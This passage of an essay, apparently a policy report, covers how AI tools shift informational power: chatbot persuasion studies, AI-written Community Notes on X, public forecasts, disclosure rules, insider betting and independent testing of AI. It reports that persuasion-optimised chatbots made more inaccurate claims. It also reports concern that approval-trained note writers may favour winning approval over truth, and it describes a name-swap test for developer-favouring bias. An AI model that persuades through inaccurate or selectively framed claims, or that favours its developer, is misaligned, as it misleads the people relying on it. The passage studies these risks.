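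The best strategy was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. Models with that instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models that were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. But one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time when it had the instruction to use facts, against 78% with other instructions. Other changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate:

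| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Having open models send whichever draft reply a second model rates most persuasive | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training open models on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (possibly chance) | +4.9 |

The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI using all the most persuasive methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out disagreeing. It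 would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, six or seven of them inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the study's average conversation.

The study gives mixed evidence on who would control persuasive AI. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was only about 1.6 points more persuasive, so the richest companies gain little from size alone. The researchers also raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. The small model can run on a laptop, so a minor political party or a fraudster could use it. But the difference in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o came from OpenAI's later training, whose details outsiders can't see. A company with better methods for this later training could have a large advantage.

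Before the 2024 US election, a companion study in Nature by Hause Lin and colleagues assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. Across the two studies, which covered four countries, opposition voters often moved by 10 points or more, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). About a third of the American effect lasted a month.

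Chatbots told to stick to the facts made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that persuasion can exploit gaps in what the models have learned. Even a chatbot that made only true claims could mislead people by leaving out the other side's best evidence, and checking its claims one by one would find no errors.

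These effects would probably be smaller in a real campaign. The researchers paid the participants, and no rival chatbot or sceptical friend interrupted them. In the Nature study, the participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds. A shift of 3.9 points on a preference scale also isn't a 3.9% swing in votes. Few people will choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a party's chatbot, but many already spend that long asking a general assistant about the news, so a company that runs a popular assistant has an audience that a campaign would have to pay for.

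### When every laboratory asks the same adviser

Scientists can usually judge evidence better than voters can, but their research could still suffer if they all took advice from the same AI tool. Groups that try different methods can learn from each other's successes. If they all adopt the best method found so far, they may never find a better one. Critics call this uniformity an epistemic monoculture.

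*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates 100 research teams. Each team makes 20 yes-or-no decisions about its methods, and the value of each decision depends on several of the others. In each round, a team may copy a more successful neighbour, experiment with one of its own decisions or ask an AI. The AI can advise on only ten of the decisions, such as those about software, and not on others, such as how to recruit patients. It advises every team to copy the most successful team's choices on those ten.

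This advice reduced the variety of methods by 25% on average. Moderate use of the AI still improved the final results when the software decisions had little to do with the other decisions. When the two kinds of decision were closely linked, the AI barely helped, and heavy use made results worse, because software that suits one team's patients may not suit another's. Highly capable teams improved faster with the AI at first but often ended up worse off than teams without it.

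Choosing at random among the top 10% of teams helped only when the decisions were easy to separate. Results improved across a much wider range of problems when the AI gave personal advice, recommending the one change that would most help a particular team.

However, the model leaves out the danger that matters most for supplier control, which is that users may not recognise bad advice. Its teams see at once whether a suggestion works and reject it if it doesn't, so bad advice wastes only one round. Real researchers often ask for help because they can't judge the answer themselves, and the harm may emerge only years later, when a journal retracts a paper. The model also assumes that every team has equal access to the AI, that none gains by publishing first, and that the personal adviser has perfect information about each team's methods and how well any change would work. Fazelpour and colleagues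 acknowledge all these limits and warn that real personalised tools might also reinforce what a researcher already believes.

The standard AI in the model also copies only methods that some team already uses. A real AI might suggest something nobody has tried, which would add variety. So the simulation shows how a monoculture could slow science down, but not how likely that is.

### Notes that both sides accept

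The best evidence against the gloomy view comes from Community Notes on X, where AI writes corrections and people with different politics decide which ones everybody sees. X's algorithm treats each rating of a note as roughly

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

μ is the average rating, and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, which in practice mostly follows the divide between left and right, and fₙ is how far the note appeals to one side. What remains is iₙ, the note's appeal to everyone, and X displays the note if iₙ is high enough.

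Suppose μ + iᵤ is 0.5 for every rater, and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. If the right rates a note 1 and the left rates it 0, the formula fits when fₙ is 0.5 and iₙ is 0, so X doesn't display the note. If both sides rate it 1, iₙ is 0.5 and X displays the note. A party can't get a note displayed just by sending more of its own supporters to rate it.

AI does well under these rules. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, on the right and in the centre found the AI notes more helpful on average, though the advantage was smaller among people with more extreme views. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes, but the AI notes usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted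 only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

A broader comparison, R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, favours AI more clearly. It covers all notes on X from September 2025 to March 2026, and found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. The AI and human writers didn't cover the same posts, so this is weaker evidence that AI writes better notes. Both studies found that raters often thought AI notes were unnecessary. Li and Bakker explain that their AI writer sometimes took jokes literally and corrected them.

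Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which isn't the same as whether it is true. X's own AI writer learns from notes that people found helpful, discards drafts that seem unlikely to win approval, and deletes notes whose early ratings are poor. This could teach it to write notes that win approval rather than notes that are true, although a false note has to convince people who normally disagree. Raters could still approve a false note if both sides believe it, or reject a true one because one side hates it. An earlier study found that 97% of a sample of notes about Covid vaccines were entirely accurate, but the study predates AI-written notes.

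The writing of X's Community Notes has become concentrated very quickly. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's own AI writer produced 52% in June. The same company now runs the social network, the scoring system and the largest writer, and supplies the AI model behind that writer.

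Its control is still limited. People do all the rating, and anyone can write a competing note. Of the posts with a displayed note, 30% had only human-written notes. X also publishes the ratings and the scoring code, which let outsiders carry out the studies above. Automating the ratings could remove some of these protections. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes an experimental system called Supernotes, which combines existing notes and tests the drafts on a simulated jury. People found the results more helpful than the best human notes. But if X replaced its human raters with such a jury, whoever built the jury would decide which corrections the public sees.

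AI note writers also depend on professional journalists. In Li and Bakker's study, 7.7% of the AI notes cited Reuters, compared with 1.6% of the human ones. The AI notes also cited the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes more often. Meta stopped paying outside fact-checkers in the United States when it introduced its own version of Community Notes. If other platforms do the same and the fact-checkers close, AI writers will have fewer reliable sources to cite.

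## Measures to spread the benefits, and how well they have worked

Most measures for spreading the benefits of better information mainly counter either the advantage some users have over others or the control suppliers have. Several are decades old, so there is evidence on who benefited, though most of it predates AI.

### Free forecasts

The most direct way to reduce the advantage some users have over others is for governments to provide the tools to everyone. When a government pays for weather satellites and models, small farmers can read the same forecasts as large ones.

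Free public forecasts can bring large returns. The economists Renato Molina and Ivan Rudik estimated in 2024 that improvements in American hurricane forecasts since 2007 had cut the cost of each hurricane by 19%, or $5 billion on average. That is more than the US government spends on weather forecasting in a year. AI may add to these savings, and some AI forecasts are also free. Google DeepMind has published its predictions of hurricanes' paths on a public website since June 2025.

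Cheap public data can also help small companies compete with big ones. Abhishek Nagaraj studied gold exploration after NASA's Landsat satellites began photographing the Earth in 1972. Once the satellites had mapped a region, the rate of gold discoveries there nearly doubled, and small exploration companies' share of the market rose from about 10% to 25%. Presumably the big companies gained less because they could already afford their own surveys.

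The best evidence on poor farmers comes from Telangana, a state in southern India. According to NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India*, the average landholding there is one hectare, and the monsoon brings 80% of annual rain. Burlig, Jina and colleagues tested a forecast that predicts the start of the monsoon about 40 days ahead, early enough for farmers to change their plans. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports that the forecast was right in each of the previous ten years, and about 73% of the time when tested on the past fifty years.

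The researchers randomly assigned 250 villages to receive the forecast, insurance against a late monsoon, or neither. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land. Those whose forecast was better than they had expected spent more on seed, fertiliser and other inputs. Insurance can also make a farmer more willing to invest, but it doesn't help her predict which kind of season to prepare for.

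These farmers changed what they produced, so the forecast passed the test for social value. The trial was also a fairer test because it assigned whole villages rather than individuals. But a trial of this size can't show what happens when millions of farmers act on the same forecast. If they all plant more rice, the price will fall, and part of the gain will go to people who buy rice.

India has since tried this on a much larger scale. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025) describes how the government sent AI forecasts of the monsoon to farmers in 13 states. Olivia Graham of Google, which supplied one of the models, told the journalist Clara Hudson that running a weather model used to require a $100 million supercomputer. The forecasts correctly predicted that the monsoon would stall for about three weeks. *India's AI monsoon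 predictions inspire investment* reports plans to use Google's model in 30 countries within two years. The Telangana trial is still better evidence on whether forecasts raise farmers' earnings, because sending forecasts to 38 million farmers doesn't prove that they earned more.

The programme gives Google limited control as a supplier. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* reports that the researchers compared several models before choosing. Farmers also find out within weeks whether the forecast was right, so India could replace a bad supplier fairly easily.

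### Who lost from the forecasts in Peru

Free forecasts can still help some people at the expense of others. In an El Niño, the Pacific off Peru warms and the anchovies that support a huge fishing industry become scarce. Forecasters warned of one in 1997. Alexander Pfaff, Kenneth Broad and Michael Glantz argued in Nature in 1999 that who benefited from the forecast depended on who was able to act. A bank could stop lending to fishing businesses and a large company could cut its workforce early, while crews and owners of small boats had few ways to protect themselves.

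Suppose an El Niño comes one year in five, and a boat owner repays a loan 90% of the time in a normal year but only 50% of the time in an El Niño year. Without a forecast, the bank expects repayment 82% of the time and has to charge about 22% interest to break even. With a perfect forecast, it can charge 11% in normal years. But in an El Niño year, when the owner needs credit most, the bank would have to charge 100%, so it doesn't lend at all.

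A forecast can hurt people if it reveals who is at risk before they have insurance. One remedy is to agree on help before anyone knows who will need it. This is better than keeping the forecast secret, because a bank could buy a private one. In Bangladesh in 2020, the World Food Programme used a flood forecast to send poor households about $53 each before the water peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that these households were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that got nothing. The money made the forecast useful to people who couldn't otherwise have afforded to act on it.

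### Telling every investor at once

Disclosure rules also address user advantage, by making organisations publish what only a few people would otherwise know. In the early 1990s, anyone who wanted to read an American company's official filings had to visit a government reading room or pay a data company for copies. Between 1993 and 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, moved companies in stages to an electronic filing system called EDGAR, and their filings soon became free online.

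Because companies joined EDGAR at different times, researchers could compare those on the system with those not yet on it. Meng Gao and Jiekun Huang reported in 2020 that individual investors' trades in a company's shares predicted its later returns better after it joined. Professional analysts also produced more information. So individual investors gained even though professionals could read the same filings.

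EDGAR didn't give everyone the information at the same time. Jonathan Rogers, Douglas Skinner and Sarah Zechman found that the SEC often delivered reports of company insiders' trades to paying subscribers several seconds before they appeared on the public website, and that prices began to move in the meantime. Frequent batch auctions would remove the value of a lead of a few millionths of a second, but traders could still profit from a lead of ten seconds.

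Until Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD) took effect in October 2000, an American company could tell a few favoured analysts that its profits would disappoint, and their clients could sell before anyone else knew. Now a company that deliberately gives important news to such analysts must give it to the public at the same time. If it discloses the news by accident, it must publish it promptly.

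Studies disagree about whether this helped. Venkat Eleswarapu and colleagues found that the extra cost of trading against better-informed people fell around the time companies announced results, especially for smaller companies' shares. But Baljit Sidhu and colleagues studied a different set of shares and estimated that this cost rose by about 36%. One possible reason for the rise is that a company that can't tell a few analysts something may tell nobody, so only its own managers know.

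Armando Gomes and colleagues found that many small companies lost analysts who had followed them, and that raising money became more expensive for small companies. Large investors also kept some of their advantage. David Solomon and Eugene Soltes studied one company's records of its private meetings and found that hedge funds made better trades in its shares after meeting its managers. The managers may not have broken any rule, since a skilled investor can learn a lot from remarks that look unimportant on their own.

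A rule for AI similar to Regulation FD might stop a supplier from selling a few clients early use of a better forecasting model. The supplier might respond by keeping the model for its own trading, as a company might respond to Regulation FD by disclosing nothing, so the rule would also have to cover the supplier's own use. Governments can also disclose what they know, as the United States did before the invasion of Ukraine, but no regulator makes them publish embarrassing information.

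### Betting on a secret raid

Disclosure can't remove an advantage that comes from a legitimate secret. A government shouldn't announce a military raid in advance, but it can forbid the people who know about it from profiting.

In April 2026 American prosecutors charged a Special Forces soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, with betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, while involved in the operation to capture him. Van Dyke allegedly staked more than $32,500 on Polymarket, mostly a few hours before the first missiles fell, and won more than $400,000 (ABC News, *New Pentagon directive bans troops from using nonpublic info to bet*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to open on 7 December (Cohen, *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*, 2026).

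Other cases involved less dramatic secrets. President Trump's teleprompter operator, Gabriel Perez, allegedly made over $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on which words Trump would use in his speeches. *Democrats press White House on prediction market betting by staff* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Perez settled with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator for these markets. He gave up the profits, paid a penalty and accepted a three-year trading ban. Prosecutors have also charged a Google employee with making more than $1 million by using inside information about what people were searching for.

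Nobody knows how common this is. Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir searched two years of Polymarket trades for bets that were unusually large, profitable, one-sided and close to the deadline. They found more than 210,000 suspicious ones, which won nearly 70% of the time and earned about $143 million. Mitts stresses in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* that this is only a statistical screen. Some of the winners relied on skilled research rather than stolen information, having built detailed county-by-county models of the 2024 election.

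American law makes a similar distinction. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, by the lawyers Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), explains that commodities law normally forbids trading on a secret only when the trader got or used it by deception, and so betrayed a source who was entitled to trust them. A soldier who knows about a raid from his orders can't lawfully bet on it, but a taxi driver who guesses because the barracks has suddenly emptied probably can. So can someone whose AI tool spots the empty car park in a satellite picture. These rules therefore limit what people can gain from privileged access, but not what they can gain from a better tool.

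In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went somewhat further, with a memo that forbids troops and civilian staff to bet using any nonpublic information, classified or not, and warns of punishment under military or federal law. He argued that enemies watch these markets, so a bet can warn them of an attack, and that someone who has bet on the date of a strike has a personal interest in that date. The second reason concerns power as well as money, because a bet could influence the decision.

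Insider bets on prediction markets can warn enemies of an attack. In February, six new Polymarket accounts made about $1.2 million from bets that the United States would strike Iran by the end of the month. Mitts and Ofir's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* describes one account that began buying 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. Polymarket trades are public, and the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* describes people who look for suspected insiders and copy their bets. The public record helps researchers find insiders, but it also lets other people infer what the insiders know.

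Some defenders of prediction markets would let insiders trade because their bets make prices more accurate. But in the Iran case, the public got about an hour's warning at best, and other traders lost money to the insiders. Suppose a contract has a 17% chance of paying $1, but one buyer in 20 knows that it will pay. To break even, a seller has to charge everyone about 21 cents instead of 17. Honest buyers then pay roughly a quarter more, and some of them will leave, so prices will no longer reflect what they know.

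The House Oversight Committee collected nearly 1,700 pages of documents from the platforms and published a staff memorandum in November. Its main findings, according to the Highland County Press' *House Oversight Committee releases memorandum on insider trading risks in prediction markets*, were that platforms had found trades that looked like insider trading, that existing insider trading laws already apply to their contracts, and that the government must stop people with security clearances from exploiting these markets. But how the law applies is still in dispute. Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, reports that the court left for trial whether Van Dyke's bets were swaps, a kind of financial contract that the CFTC regulates.

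Enforcement is harder. Kalshi told ABC News that it had opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026. Its checks include comparing users' names with lists of campaign staff. But Mitts says that most informed trading is very difficult or impossible to detect, and that Van Dyke was easy to trace because he used a personal email address. Mitts would make platforms legally liable if they know that someone keeps exploiting inside information and don't investigate. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that a CFTC rule will also make exchanges collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027. Honest traders will lose some privacy as a result.

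These rules are too new for anyone to know whether they work, but the history of insider trading laws offers a clue. Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk found that, of 103 countries with stock markets, 87 had laws against insider trading by the late 1990s, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. The cost to companies of raising money from investors did not change when a country passed a law, but it fell significantly after the first prosecution. Countries that start to prosecute may be improving other things at the same time, but the result suggests that the Van Dyke case could matter more than the memos.

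### Helping the watchdogs first

Early or subsidised access would give journalists, courts, legislatures and civil society groups good tools before the people they watch gain too large an advantage. Forethought's 2024 essay argues that if the tools become powerful enough, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that each can check the others.

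The closest precedent comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding flaws in software for general release. It first gave the model, with up to $100 million of free use, to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. The organisations could fix these before attackers had similar tools.

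This served everyone's interest because repairing widely used software protects even people who have never heard of the model. Giving a newspaper early access can also benefit the public if it publishes what it finds. Giving a political party early access probably won't, since the party has a strong reason to keep a good election forecast to itself. A programme that can help only a few users should therefore start with those who will publish their findings.

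The forecasts would be cheap. Giving 500 local newspapers 1,000 forecasts each per year, at $8 a forecast, would cost $4 million a year. But a newsroom also needs someone with the time and skill to ask good questions, and paying that person would cost far more. When researchers offered American legislators a free dashboard of their constituents' opinions, only 11% opened it.

Legislatures have had more success when they hired their own analysts. Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, partly to stop depending on President Nixon's figures. The office publishes its forecasts, regularly checks their accuracy, and has found them about as accurate as the White House's. That gives every member of Congress, and every voter, a second opinion on the budget. But a legislature can also abolish such an office, as Congress did in 1995 with its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised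 it on science and cost only about $22 million a year.

Early access can make supplier control worse. If an AI company chooses which newspapers get its best model, those newspapers have a reason not to offend it. Anthropic's early-access list included some of the richest companies in the world. A public body could reduce the problem by buying access from several suppliers and allocating it by published rules, or by lottery if too many people apply. A lottery would also let researchers compare applicants who got access with those who didn't, which would provide the first good evidence on whether these measures work.

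### Letting outsiders test the tools

The main response to supplier control is to make tools more open. Suppliers can publish a tool's test results, let auditors inspect how it works or, at the most open, release a model that anyone can run. Forethought wants tools to leave a record that outsiders can inspect, so that people who disagree about which tool to trust can settle the question with evidence. It hopes this will also reduce the risk of trust lock-in, because users could see when a newer tool was better.

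An evaluator can sometimes find a bias without knowing the right answer. Forethought suggests asking an AI pairs of questions that differ only in how the answers would affect its developer. Suppose an evaluator asks a tool to choose between its developer's product and a rival's in 100 cases, and it chooses the developer's product 65 times. The evaluator then swaps the names and leaves everything else the same. An impartial tool would now choose the product with the developer's name 35 times. If it still chooses the product with that name 65 times, the tool is recommending some products because of the name alone.

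Forethought also suggests quizzing people about a subject after they have talked to an AI about related topics. If they do worse than people who didn't use the AI, the AI may be misleading them, even if every sentence it gave them was true. Evaluators could also check whether an AI contradicts itself when talking to different audiences.

Such tests cost much less than building a leading tool. Forethought therefore proposes that well-meaning organisations with little money focus on publicly evaluating other people's tools, which would also give rich developers a reason to improve. The Forecasting Research Institute already does this for forecasts with ForecastBench. Evaluators still have to build the tests for research summaries and arguments.

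Auditors' independence depends on who pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues persuaded the regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies that hire their own evaluators could create the same conflict of interest.

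Even an independent evaluator could become a supplier that everybody has to trust. Forethought would like several institutions with different politics to test the same systems. If evaluators who normally disagree reach the same verdict, more people have a reason to believe it. Forethought also suggests a law against paying developers to make their AI favour somebody, but warns that laws against AI falsehoods could become political weapons.

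The main objection to openness is that it also helps manipulators. Two finance researchers published a list of words that computers could use to detect bad news in company filings. Sean Cao, Wei Jiang and colleagues found that companies whose filings were often read by machines then began to avoid those words. They also found that these companies made their filings easier for machines to process. An open tool for judging arguments would let a propagandist test a thousand drafts in private and publish the one that scored best. Open models can also persuade people, as the small one that matched GPT-4o did.

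Keeping a scoring method secret doesn't protect people from the company that supplies it. The company can still test its own propaganda against the method, as can anyone who buys access, so only outsiders are kept from looking for its weaknesses. The case for openness is therefore strongest where the supplier is already powerful, and weakest for a model used mainly for persuasion.

Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by publishing how a test works while keeping some of the questions secret. If a tool gets 95% of the published questions right but only 80% of equally difficult secret ones, its developer has probably trained it for the test. Forecasting tests are safer still because their answers don't exist yet and so can't be leaked. Releasing a model is riskier than publishing its test results because the developer can't take the model back.

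The table rates evidence as strong when a trial or staged rollout of the measure itself found benefits. Evidence is moderate when it comes from a related field, mixed when studies disagree, and weak when it consists only of examples or arguments.

| Measure | Danger it answers | Evidence that it works | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free public forecasts | User advantage | Strong: farmers in Telangana changed their plans to suit the season | Lenders and employers may use them against people who can't adapt |
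| Free company filings (EDGAR) | User advantage | Strong: individual investors traded better | Companies write for the machines that read them |
| Equal disclosure (Regulation FD) | User advantage | Mixed: studies disagree on trading costs | Companies may reveal less, and small ones lose analysts |
| Bans on betting with privileged information | User advantage | Moderate: raising money became cheaper after countries first prosecuted insider trading | Less privacy for traders, and sometimes less accurate prices |
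| Early access for watchdogs | User advantage | Weak: one precedent in computer security | Suppliers may choose friendly watchdogs |
| Independent public testing | Supplier control | Moderate: auditors in Gujarat became more honest when factories stopped paying them | Developers may train for the test |
| Open models and methods | Supplier control, and some user advantage | Weak: outsiders can check Community Notes, but nobody has measured the effect on power | Manipulators can use them too |
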